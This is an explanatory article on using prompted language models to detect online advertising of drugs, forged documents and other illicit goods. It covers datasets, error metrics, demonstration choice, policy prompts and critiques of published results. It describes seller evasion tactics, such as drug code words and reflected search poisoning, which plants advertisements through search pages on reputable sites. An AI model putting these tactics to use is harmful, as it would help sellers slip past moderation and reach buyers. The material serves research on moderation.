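# Using language models to moderate illicit promotion: new abuse types and the limits of prompt-based classification

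## What is illicit promotion, and how can a prompted language model detect it?

Illicit promotion is the online advertising of illegal or banned goods and services, such as drugs, weapons, forged documents, money laundering and hacking. It appears in posts, paid advertisements and search entries. The advertisement usually gives a contact, most often an account on a messaging app, through which the buyer and seller arrange the sale.

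Platforms have mostly looked for illicit promotion with classifiers, programs that learn to sort content from thousands of examples that people have labelled. A platform can instead describe the task in a large language model's input, called the prompt, and read the classification from the output, with no further training. This is prompt-based classification, and it is most appealing for kinds of abuse too new for anyone to have labelled examples.

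A detector has to recognise illicit promotion in a post's pictures and username as well as its text. *Detecting and Understanding the Promotion of Illicit Goods and Services on Twitter* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one post with a handwritten Thai note beside bags of what looks like heroin, and another whose text is a harmless English sentence but whose Chinese username and pictures advertise forged certificates. Illicit promotion also includes paid advertising. According to Reuters reporting collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta projected internally in late 2024 that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. That figure covers more than illicit promotion because it includes scams of every kind.

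What counts as illicit depends on the place. X's advertising policy, *Illegal products and services*, bans the promotion of whatever is illegal "in a given jurisdiction". Wang and colleagues count gambling and surrogacy as illicit, although Twitter's rules on illegal trade did not. One of their reasons is that China prohibits surrogacy, and 68% of the surrogacy posts they found were in Chinese. A detector therefore applies a definition that somebody chose, and another platform may choose a different one.

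The material also keeps changing. Sellers work on several platforms at once. Wang and colleagues manually searched other platforms for terms that had led them to illicit posts on Twitter, and found similar posts for 83% of the terms on Facebook, 52% on TikTok and 35% on YouTube. Sellers also reword their offers. In Chinese drug posts, "pork" means methamphetamine and "leaves" means marijuana, and a list of 108 such code words matched 31% of all the illicit posts collected. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes the promotion of a newer product, apps that make synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. Much of this promotion comes from the apps' own users, who post referral links on Reddit to earn free credits.

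### Two collections

Much of the evidence on using prompts to detect illicit promotion is based on two collections of text, one from Twitter (now X) and one from search engines.

Wang and colleagues gathered the Twitter collection between November 2022 and April 2023. Their program searched for hashtags and accounts linked to known illicit posts, ran a classifier over the results, and took search terms for the next round from the posts it flagged. It scanned over 53 million posts and flagged 12.4 million, which a second classifier sorted into ten categories plus "others". Pornography and sexual services made up 70% of the flagged posts, gambling 13% and drugs 8%.

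Wang and colleagues report that over 90% of these posts were still reachable two months after publication, but almost 80% were gone after six months. Twitter may have noticed some of the reachable posts and left them up. The sample also excludes posts that Twitter removed before the crawler reached them, so it overstates how long posts survived. In 92% of cases, posts disappeared because Twitter suspended the whole account. Accounts behind short-lived posts had published an average of 379 illicit posts, compared with 62 for accounts behind longer-lived ones. Twitter seems to have detected sellers more by how much they posted than by their wording.

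The search collection comes from *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024). Many websites have a search page that copies the visitor's query from the web address into the page title, even when the search finds nothing. Without breaking into the site, a seller can write an advertisement into such an address and spread the link around the web. A search engine then indexes the page, and the advertisement appears in its results under the name of a reputable site. On 26 September 2023, the top 20 results of a Google search in Chinese for "USA diploma" were all advertisements for fake certificates, some of them under yahoo.com.

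Wu and colleagues collected nearly 12 million distinct texts of this kind in 14 categories, on more than 60,000 abused websites. They searched in November 2022 and again a year later, which gives a rare measure of turnover. In the second round, 95% of the texts had not appeared in the first. A reworded advertisement counts as a new text, so contacts are a better measure of turnover, and 77% of those were also new. Drug sales rose from 1.2% to 4.0% of the texts, while gambling fell from 27% to 20%, probably because 2022 had a football World Cup and 2023 did not.

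Both collections are weaker as evidence because classifiers produced the totals and category shares, and people checked only samples. The languages are also unevenly represented, with Chinese accounting for 88% of the search texts and 49% of the Twitter posts.

### The label-and-retrain cycle

The classifiers behind these collections use the older method, in which a team defines its categories, labels examples by hand, trains a model on them, deploys it, and repeats the work when the content changes.

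For Twitter, two people labelled posts independently and settled their disagreements. The team then trained a rough classifier, searched its output for mistakes, added the corrected posts to the training data and trained again, until no new category turned up. They used the resulting 8,408 illicit and 4,773 harmless posts to fine-tune a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Fine-tuning means further training a model's weights on labelled examples of the task. The search study used 3,767 labelled texts to separate illicit from harmless and another 7,246 to tell the categories apart. The method is still in use. Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned much newer models on 3,342 texts from dark-web sites for a task with 40 fixed categories, an average of about 84 texts per category, with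 fewer for the rare ones.

A classifier can only return the labels it has, which is the clearest reason it fails to identify new categories of illicit promotion. Wu and colleagues found too few advertisements for ghost-writing and private detectives to train on, so they put them under "Others", a label that ended up covering roughly 158,000 texts. Labelling is the next obstacle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cold-start problem, in which detection cannot begin until labelled examples exist, and human moderators cannot produce them as fast as new slang and schemes appear.

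Classifying a text simply as illicit or harmless is a partial exception. Wu and colleagues chose a random forest for this, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees, because it handled over 11,000 texts a second, compared with 267 for BERT. Its features describe the form of a text (the length, the brackets and emojis, and the marks that stand for messaging apps), not what is on sale. It would probably catch a seller of an entirely new product who kept to the usual format, but it might miss one who advertised familiar drugs in a different way.

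### Counting the errors

Comparing this method with prompting requires a few measures, which are easiest to learn from a table. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 posts, of which 400 are illicit.

| | Illicit | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 96 | 456 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,504 | 9,544 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rule, here 400 of 10,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of illicit posts that the detector flags, here 360 of 400, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are illicit, here 360 of 456, or 79%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags, here 96 of 9,600, or 1%. A false positive rate of 1% can still leave about one in five flags wrong, because that rate is measured against all 9,600 harmless posts, while precision is measured against the 456 flagged posts.

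F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.84 in this example, and it is high only when precision and recall are both high. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.6%, but a detector that flagged nothing would still score 96%.

Wang and colleagues ran their classifier on a random sample of the whole Twitter stream. It flagged between 2.7% and 4.8% of posts, depending on the day, which is a rough estimate of how common illicit promotion is. They report a precision of 96.8%, a false positive rate of 0.12% and a recall of 99.4%.

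The recall figure is probably too high. For an earlier test, they describe checking by hand 500 posts that the classifier had flagged and 500 that it had passed. If they used the same numbers here, the reported percentages correspond to 484 correct flags and about three illicit posts among the 500 passed. But the classifier passes some 96% of the stream, so each missed post in the sample represents far more traffic than each correct flag does. Adjusting for this lowers recall to about 86%. Misses are much harder to count than wrong flags, and because this estimate depends on about three of them, it could be well off in either direction.

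### One post, three prompts

Now take an invented post of a kind that neither collection has a category for:

> Licence exam coming up? Our people sit it for you, online or at the test centre. Pay after you pass. ✈ [account name]

The simplest way to put this to a language model is a zero-shot prompt, which has instructions and no examples:

> Decide whether the text below advertises illegal or banned goods or services. Answer with one word, "illicit" or "benign".

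The post follows, and the model outputs the word it computes as the most likely continuation. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so any information it has about the word "illicit" comes from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of general text. The model may connect paid exam-sitting with fraud, or the friendly tone may lead it to treat the offer as tutoring and lean towards "benign". Sellers commonly use the aeroplane in place of the name Telegram, so it is another clue if the model has learned that use.

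A platform can add labelled examples, called demonstrations, to the prompt before the post. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model stores nothing afterwards.

> Illicit: "Passports and ID cards, all countries, chip included. ✈ [account name]"
>
> Benign: "Evening course for the nursing licence exam. First lesson free."

The two examples help show the model how illicit promotion differs from harmless promotion and what illicit offers tend to look like, but neither is about taking an exam for someone else. They could also mislead the model, because the only one that mentions an exam is harmless, and the model might treat the mention of an exam as a sign that a post is harmless.

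The remaining option is a policy prompt, which contains the platform's written rules:

> Offering to take a test or obtain a licence in another person's name is not allowed. Tutoring, practice papers, and news, complaints and discussion about cheating are allowed.

Platforms' published rules already look much like this. X's *Illegal and Regulated Behaviors* lists forbidden acts under each heading, and Meta's *Restricted Goods and Services* bans trade in certain goods but allows discussion of their sale in shops. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models built to take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. A traditional classifier instead has to infer the rule from labels, so it must be retrained when the rule changes. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies in prompt form, including one on age-restricted goods and services.

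OpenAI recommends the approach for harms that are still emerging and for platforms with few labelled samples. It acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that running a reasoning model over all of a platform's content is slow and expensive. A platform can put both rules and demonstrations in the same prompt.

### What "new" can mean

The exam post is new in only one respect, and claims about detecting new abuse are easy to misread unless the writer specifies what is new about it.

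A category can be new to the prompt's demonstrations or to its policy. The prompt above has an example of forged passports but none of exam-sitting, so exam-sitting is an unseen category for that prompt until someone adds a labelled example. Before the policy had a clause about tests and licences, the model would have had to connect the post to a general rule, such as X's ban on facilitating illegal activity. Someone at the platform can write that clause in a minute, but only after learning that the trade exists.

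It is much harder to establish that a category is new to the model itself. People have long paid others to sit their exams, and any large body of text will contain accounts of it, so a model that flags a post offering this service may be applying something it learned in pretraining. The same is true of drugs, gambling and forged diplomas, even if a researcher carefully keeps them out of the prompt. A fair test would need a product or code word that first appeared after the developer had finished collecting the training data. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) merged the Twitter and search collections into one test set and used "unseen" for categories that they left out of the demonstrations.

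## How do the examples in the prompt change the verdict?

In *Seeing the Unseen*, published in March 2026, Wu and colleagues separately varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt, how they were chosen, their labels and their order. Each of these affected the results, and a bad choice could make the detector perform worse than it did with no demonstrations.

The dataset for classifying items as illicit or benign has 5,600 items, drawn equally from the Twitter and search collections. Half are illicit. The training set has 4,480 items and the test set has 1,120. A second dataset has 6,500 items, with 500 in each of 13 classes: twelve kinds of illicit promotion and one benign class. It is 68% Chinese and 20% English. Illicit promotion makes up half of the first dataset but only a few per cent of real Twitter traffic, so precision on its test set is a poor guide to precision on a live platform.

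The researchers tested six open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They dropped Gemma, the smallest, because it failed to return a permitted label in up to 59% of cases. Mistral-7B did best, so they used it for most of the experiments. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which matters because some of the effects below depend on size.

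### The number and choice of examples

Wu and colleagues first tested from 0 to 128 randomly chosen demonstrations, averaging each result over ten draws. On the two-way task, Mistral, Llama and Qwen improved steadily up to about 32 demonstrations and then levelled off. The two Phi-3 models did better or worse depending on which examples were drawn, then improved sharply between 16 and 32. On the 13-way task, performance was still rising at 128. The tasks differ partly because 32 demonstrations spread over 13 classes leave only two or three for each.

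Adding examples can also make results worse. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, tested prompts with one to ten examples on ten datasets of news and tweets and found no steady improvement. On one set of political articles, the F1 of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.75 with one example to 0.59 with ten. Those articles were several hundred words long, so ten of them made a very long prompt. Illicit advertisements are mostly short, which may be why Wu and colleagues could add many more examples before the gains stopped.

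They then compared random choice with two kinds of retrieval, in which a program picks new demonstrations for each post under review. One kind, BM25, ranks the labelled items by the words they share with the post. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It ranks the items by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is

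cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the exam-sitting post in the previous section, randomly chosen examples might be advertisements for casinos and drugs, while retrieval would search for labelled items about tests and licences.

Retrieving demonstrations by embeddings or by word overlap worked better than choosing them at random, especially with eight demonstrations or fewer. With 32 or more, the gap narrowed on the two-way task but stayed wide on the 13-way task. Embeddings usually did as well as word overlap or slightly better.

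Another experiment helps explain why retrieval works. Wu and colleagues put an exact copy of the post to be classified, with its correct label, among as many as 127 unrelated demonstrations. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small still gave the right answer almost every time, while Qwen did worse as the number of irrelevant examples grew. Most of these small models can therefore find one relevant example in a long prompt and reuse its label. An exact copy is the easiest case, but sellers do recycle their wording. Wu and colleagues don't mention removing near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets, so some of the benefit of retrieval may come from copying the label of an almost identical advertisement.

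Typical examples can work better than examples similar to the post under review. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, on posts from the social network Bluesky. Most did best with typical examples, the ten posts closest to the average embedding for each label. Examples chosen for similarity made the models flag too many posts.

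### What the labels contribute

To test whether the example texts alone were enough, Wu and colleagues gave Mistral 32 unlabeled demonstrations. The model did worse than with no demonstrations. It classified most texts as illicit, so its false positive rate was 42%, compared with 8% when the demonstrations were labeled.

The researchers also changed the label words. One version swapped them, so that illicit advertisements carried the label "benign" and harmless texts the label "illicit". Another used symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 demonstrations, the ordinary labels worked best on the two-way task. With 32 or more, the swapped labels and the symbols worked as well or slightly better, so the model seemed to be following the pattern in the demonstrations regardless of what the words normally meant. On the 13-way task, meaningful labels such as "gambling" worked much better than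 symbols at every number of demonstrations.

The standard prompt defines each label, and Wu and colleagues don't state whether they swapped those definitions when they swapped the labels. If they did, the model could have followed the written definitions without working anything out from the examples.

### Recognising a task or learning one

The usual explanation for such results comes from a group of papers published in 2023, about models that are now obsolete. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the demonstrations only help the model identify a task that it already knows from pretraining, such as telling spam from ordinary mail. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from the way the demonstrations pair texts with labels. If a model relied on recognition alone,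 the pairing would make no difference:

P(label | post, labelled pairs) = P(label | post, the texts, the labels)

On the right-hand side, the model has the same texts and the same labels but no information about which belongs to which.

Pan and colleagues separated recognizing the task from learning which inputs go with which labels, using 16 classification datasets and models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the demonstrations had random labels, the models could only recognize the task. Accuracy stayed above chance even in the smallest models, but it hardly rose with more examples or larger models. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols and removed the instructions, the models had to learn the pairing. Small models did badly at this regardless of the number of examples, while large ones improved with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3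 model was as accurate with symbols as with ordinary labels.

Swapped labels are a harder test because the model has to go against what the words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the swap would score close to zero. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the swap. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in carrying out requests, made Google's PaLM models worse at following the swap. With every label swapped, accuracy fell as low as 31% for the untuned models but never below random guessing for the tuned ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually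 performed significantly worse with swapped labels, even with the largest number of examples tried.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, returned to small models, running the swapped-label test on eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight examples in the prompt. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B gave the swapped label 53% of the time and the true label 47% of the time, so it followed neither rule consistently. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples in a prompt cannot override the meaning of label words in models of this size. He also points out that no answer was both true and in line with the swap, but that was inevitable because a swapped label always differs from the true one.

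Eight demonstrations may have been too few. Wu and colleagues found that Mistral also did badly with swapped labels when given eight, and caught up only at 32. If they left the definitions in the prompt unchanged, a 7-billion-parameter model can learn a swapped rule from enough examples, and Krishna Kumar's conclusion is too broad.

There is also evidence from inside the models that recognition and learning are separate processes. At each position in a text, a language model builds up an internal state, a long list of numbers, and compares it with a vector for every word it could produce next. Parts of the model called attention heads add information from earlier positions to this state. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored the heads in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, using prompts with eight demonstrations. A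 head scores highly for recognition if much of its output, a, lies in the space spanned by the vectors of the label words. The size of that part is ‖Pa‖. For two labels with vectors w, the score for learning is

task-learning score = a · (w_correct − w_wrong) / ‖Pa‖

A head with a high learning score raises the correct label above the wrong one. The heads that scored highest for recognition were mostly different from those that scored highest for learning. Yang and colleagues also looked at induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. These overlapped far more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. Copying from the demonstrations therefore seems mainly to help the model recognize that the answer is either "illicit" or "benign", and to help less with choosing the correct one.

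For illicit promotion, this suggests that a few examples should be enough when the platform's rule matches what the model already associates with the word "illicit", as it probably does for heroin or stolen passwords. The Twitter collection also treats surrogacy as illicit, but that rule is less widely shared, so the model may have to learn it from the examples. If the prompt has no examples of surrogacy, the model will probably classify it less reliably.

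Examples can also fit more than one rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) treats demonstrations as evidence about a hidden task and checks whether they are consistent with only one task. The two demonstrations in the previous section, an illicit offer of passports and a harmless evening course, fit both "forged documents are illicit" and "anything with an aeroplane symbol is illicit". Adding a harmless post with an aeroplane symbol would rule out the second. A platform that chooses examples by hand would benefit from including such cases, which random selection may miss.

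### Order and the last label

The order of the examples in a prompt can change the verdict. Wu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the same examples and measured how much F1 varied. With eight examples on the two-way task, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.048, so two prompts with the same examples in different orders could easily differ by 0.05 or more. With 64 examples, it was only 0.006. On the 13-way task, it stayed between 0.013 and 0.018 regardless of the number of examples. For very short prompts, Wu and colleagues suggest averaging the results over several orders, although each extra order means running the model again.

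Shuffling the examples usually mixes the labels. When Wu and colleagues instead grouped them by label, accuracy fell in prompts with 32 or more examples. The model also leaned towards the label nearest the post under review, an effect called recency bias. It flagged many more harmless posts when the illicit examples came last, and fewer when the benign ones did, at the risk of missing illicit posts. A program that lists its illicit examples after its benign ones would therefore raise the false positive rate, even if nobody meant to make the detector stricter.

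Examples can change how readily a model flags posts, as in recency bias, without improving its ability to tell harmful posts from harmless ones. Either change can affect F1. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, separated the two using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which doesn't depend on the platform's threshold for flagging. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that accept text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer, and gave them the five most similar past decisions as examples. Jev generally got better at telling posts apart, while Laya often just flagged more or fewer of them. Wu and colleagues report no comparable measure, so some of the gains they found from adding examples could be shifts in how readily the model flags.

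### Does prompting need 22 times fewer labels?

*Seeing the Unseen* claims that in-context learning matches fine-tuning while using 22 times fewer labelled examples. On the two-way task, Wu and colleagues compared prompted Mistral with a version fine-tuned using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuning rows below show the best result from three training lengths.

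| Method | Labelled items | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 128 per prompt | 92.3% | 95.5% | 0.939 | 7.3% |
| In-context learning | 200 per prompt | 93.8% | 94.7% | 0.943 | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 560 | 77.2% | 98.9% | 0.867 | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,120 | 85.8% | 98.7% | 0.917 | 15.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 4,480 | 91.7% | 98.8% | 0.952 | 8.2% |

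The claim comes from dividing 4,480 by 200. The two methods have similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes. Based on the reported rates, in a test set of 1,120 items the prompt missed about 28 illicit posts and wrongly flagged about 34 harmless ones, while the best fine-tuned model missed about 6 and wrongly flagged about 48. The difference in total errors, 62 against 54, could be due to chance, but the difference in missed posts probably isn't. A platform that cares most about catching sellers would therefore prefer the fine-tuned model.

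The larger problem is that Wu and colleagues counted only the 200 demonstrations in each prompt. For this comparison, they used embedding retrieval to choose the 200 labelled items most similar to each post, and they don't state how many items the program chose from. However, their random demonstrations came from the training split, which has 4,480 items, the same number as the largest fine-tuning run. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, also describe drawing demonstrations from the 80% of the data set aside for training. The program therefore almost certainly had all 4,480 items to choose from. People would then have had to label as many items for the prompt as for fine-tuning, which eliminates the 22-fold saving. The same objection applies to the 13-way task, where 64 retrieved demonstrations did better than fine-tuning on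 5,200 items.

It is also unclear how 200 demonstrations fit into the prompt. According to a footnote elsewhere in the study, a test with 128 was left out because of Mistral's context limit, the amount of text the model can take in at once.

A fair test would label 200 items once and put those same items in every prompt. The study's closest experiment used random demonstrations, which don't need a large pool. Wu and colleagues report that 32 to 64 random demonstrations gave an F1 of about 0.86, roughly what fine-tuning reached with 280 to 560 items. That is about 4 to 18 times fewer items, depending on which ends of the ranges are compared, but the F1 is well below the headline result.

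Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that a small set of labels can be enough. With 128 random demonstrations, Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 0.97 on both toxic comments and spam text messages. Those datasets are public and several years old, so the model's pretraining data may have included some of the items. In a harder test that combined toxicity, spam and negative sentiment, 48 random demonstrations gave an F1 of 0.887 on the public datasets but only 0.795 on real posts from the social network Mastodon. Using labelled Mastodon posts as the demonstrations, each with a short reason for its label, raised the Mastodon score to 0.875. Even a small set of labels may therefore need to come from the platform where the detector will run.

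Other comparisons also suggest that much of the performance comes from having a large stock of labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a test on images in five classes. Precision was 65% to 72%, depending on the class, for a prompt with a fixed set of examples, and 80% to 85% for fine-tuning. A system that retrieved similar labelled cases and took a vote among them reached 85% to 95%, with no model making the final classification. Maggini and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually beat prompting. On one set of political news, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.80 after fine-tuning on about 45,000 articles, and 0.47 when they prompted it to reason step by step.

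A platform can update retrieval more quickly than a fine-tuned model. Once a moderator labels an exam-sitting advertisement and adds it to the pool, the program can use it for the next similar post without retraining. However, the model has to process up to 200 old posts every time it judges a new one.

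## Can a written policy take the place of examples?

A policy prompt is the quickest way to extend a detector to a new kind of abuse because it needs no labelled posts. This holds only if the model can apply the policy without examples.

Most of the evidence on this question concerns harms other than illicit promotion. The most detailed test is ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. Its labels cover sexual content, nudity, graphic violence, self-harm, threats, rudeness and intolerance, but not illicit sales. Bluesky's guidelines ban trade in drugs, weapons and stolen goods, but an advertisement for any of these could only be labelled "other-unsafe", which models were told to use as a last resort. ModerationBench is therefore evidence of how well models apply a platform's rules in general, but only indirect evidence about illicit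 promotion.

The posts come in four sets of 1,000:

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal numbers from each month, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Posts without a label, but close in meaning to the Moderated set | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified news, academic, government and similar organisations | 0% |

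Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, using Bluesky's definitions and a shared set of rules for borderline cases. A third settled any disagreements the two could not resolve through discussion. Agreement was high overall, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.81. On the Random set, however, the two initially disagreed about 31 posts, more than were finally judged unsafe. Most disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. None of the labels came from professional moderators.

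### What, why and how

Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into three layers and tested models with different combinations of them. The "what" layer, which was in every prompt, defines each label in a sentence and has 242 words. The "why" layer is Bluesky's community guidelines, 1,574 words on the principles behind moderation and the kinds of expression the platform protects. The "how" layer has 1,198 words on what falls under each label and what is exempt. Together they come to about 3,000 words, which is short for a platform; by the same count, X's policy has about 9,400 words and Meta's about 26,300.

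Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft much of the "how" layer from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's automatic labels. A platform using its own internal rules might get better or worse results.

With only the "what" layer, the models flagged far more of the Random posts than the human annotators did. Adding detail roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The "how" layer helped every model. The "why" layer helped some more than others, and adding it to the "how" layer sometimes increased flagging slightly. Few verdicts changed, and the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 kept the same decision on about 95% of Random posts whichever layers the prompt had. But when only 2% or 3% of posts are unsafe, removing 10 or 20 wrong flags per 1,000 posts improves precision a lot.

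Adding detail to a label's definition can prevent wrong flags. For example, the short definition of rudeness includes "crude language", so a model might flag someone who swears about a late train. The "how" layer exempts crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group. However, Majumdar and colleagues don't report AUROC for the different prompts, so part of the gain could come from models flagging less content overall.

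### Results on random posts

With all three layers in the prompt, the results on the Random set were:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

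The last two columns are estimates from the reported scores, which fit a total of 24 unsafe posts, although the 2.7% in the earlier table would mean 27. With so few unsafe posts, the ranking is uncertain. Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 seem to have flagged the same number of unsafe posts, and about nine wrong flags account for the whole difference in their F1. Even allowing only for chance, a model that flags 16 of 24 unsafe posts could have a true recall anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

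All four models flagged several times as many unsafe posts as Bluesky's own system did, a difference too large to be due to chance. Bluesky's recall is low partly because of how its system is designed. It automatically labels sexual, graphic and self-harm images when Hive's score passes a fixed threshold, but leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators, who cannot look at every post. The language models checked all the text as well as the images.

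The models differ much less on the other sets. On the Moderated set, where most posts are unsafe, all four had an F1 of 0.92, and none flagged anything in the Safe set. A platform that tested a policy prompt only on clear violations and clearly harmless posts would therefore learn little about how the prompt performs on ordinary traffic.

### Comparing the policy with examples

Majumdar and colleagues also tested prompts containing ten typical posts for each of the nine labels and ten safe posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 with these prompts and 0.60 with the full policy. By the same estimate as above, the difference is one wrong flag. The example prompts kept the one-sentence definitions, so the examples replaced only the policy's "why" and "how" layers.

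For Gemma 4, the examples raised recall from 0.67 to 0.92 but lowered precision from 0.42 to 0.31, and F1 fell to 0.47. GPT-5.6's recall also rose and its precision fell, but its F1 barely changed. A platform that would rather check extra posts than miss harmful ones might still prefer to include the examples. Better examples might also have improved the results. These came from Bluesky's own moderation decisions, and the researchers judged 16% of the Moderated set to be harmless, so some may have been mislabeled.

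The written policy was much cheaper to use than examples. Running all 4,000 posts through Gemini 3.5 cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with typical examples. With GPT-5.6 it cost $63 with the policy, or less than 2 cents a post, and $2,001 with examples, or 50 cents a post. Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long per post with examples as with the full policy. For posts with both text and an image, switching from the short definitions to the full policy slowed it only from 61 to 49 posts a minute. Much of the extra cost of examples came from their pictures, so the gap should be smaller for illicit advertisements that are only a line or two of text.

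Examples can also trigger a provider's safety filter. In the example-driven tests, Google's filter blocked 11.4% of the Moderated posts before Gemini 3.5 could classify them, compared with at most 0.7% when the prompt had only instructions. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that explicit images among the examples were responsible. A prompt full of drug advertisements might also trigger the filter. None of the open models refused any of the instruction-driven requests.

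To keep the prompts from getting too long, Majumdar and colleagues never combined the full policy with examples. Mazzoni and Failla did, using the rules of Reddit communities and Facebook's hate-speech policy. When the prompt already had the complete list of rules, adding similar past decisions generally helped Jev choose the exact rule a post had broken, but did not reliably help Laya. So at least for Jev, past decisions provided information that the written rules did not.

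### The wording of a definition

A more detailed policy doesn't help every model. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions of hate speech and identified 14 elements in them, such as the target, the likely consequences and the exceptions. They then combined these elements into new definitions, keeping the wording of each element fixed, and tested the definitions on three small models that are now old, without giving the models any examples.

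The three models responded differently. On HateCheck, a collection of artificial test statements, Llama 3's macro-F1 (the average of F1 for hateful and non-hateful statements) was 84.8% without a definition and no higher than 80.1% with one. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's training data included HateCheck, which would inflate its score without a definition. Mistral improved from 78.6% to 81.7% when the definition listed the protected characteristics, described the consequences of hate speech and mentioned that it can be implicit. Flan-T5 gained about four points from a fuller description of the target, but more clauses brought no further improvement.

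A clause written to prevent one kind of mistake usually reduced it but sometimes increased another. Without a definition, Mistral misclassified 35% of the statements that look hateful but are not. A definition with a clause on exceptions cut this to 23%, but Mistral then missed 29% of disguised or indirect hate speech, up from about a fifth. An illicit-promotion policy could have the same problem. If it exempts customer complaints, a seller could disguise an advertisement as one.

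The models had the most trouble with statements that condemn hate speech. Even Llama 3 misclassified 94% of them, apparently because they contain the same words as the hate speech they criticise. A police warning that quotes a drug advertisement would be similarly difficult, although newer models may handle it better.

Rewording a definition can also change a model's score, even when the content stays the same. On real social media comments, Llama 3 scored 74.2% with the dataset's own definition and 70.7% with one that had the same elements in different words. A platform therefore has to test the exact text of a new rule, and retest it when changing models. Testing requires some labelled posts, though far fewer than training a classifier.

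### Rules that differ from what the model has learned

As with examples, a written rule is probably harder to apply when it bans something the model would normally treat as acceptable. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to measure how often a written policy changes a verdict in such cases. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to allow or remove 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, first with no policy and then with a stricter or more lenient one. They then calculated

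override success rate = conflicting items whose verdict changed / all conflicting items

The rate ranged from 10% to 80%. Under the stricter policies, which are the closest match to a new ban, it was 10% for Llama and 67% for Mistral on health claims. On the social media posts, it was 48% for Llama and 58% for Mistral.

These figures probably understate how well the models followed the policies. For each model and topic, the shares of items in conflict with the lenient and the strict policy add up to exactly 100%. Barreto and colleagues therefore seem to have counted every item that a model first allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy. That would include well-supported health claims and inoffensive posts, which the stricter policy also allows, so a model that correctly kept allowing them would lower the success rate. Some of the apparent resistance may be real, but these rates can't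 show how much.

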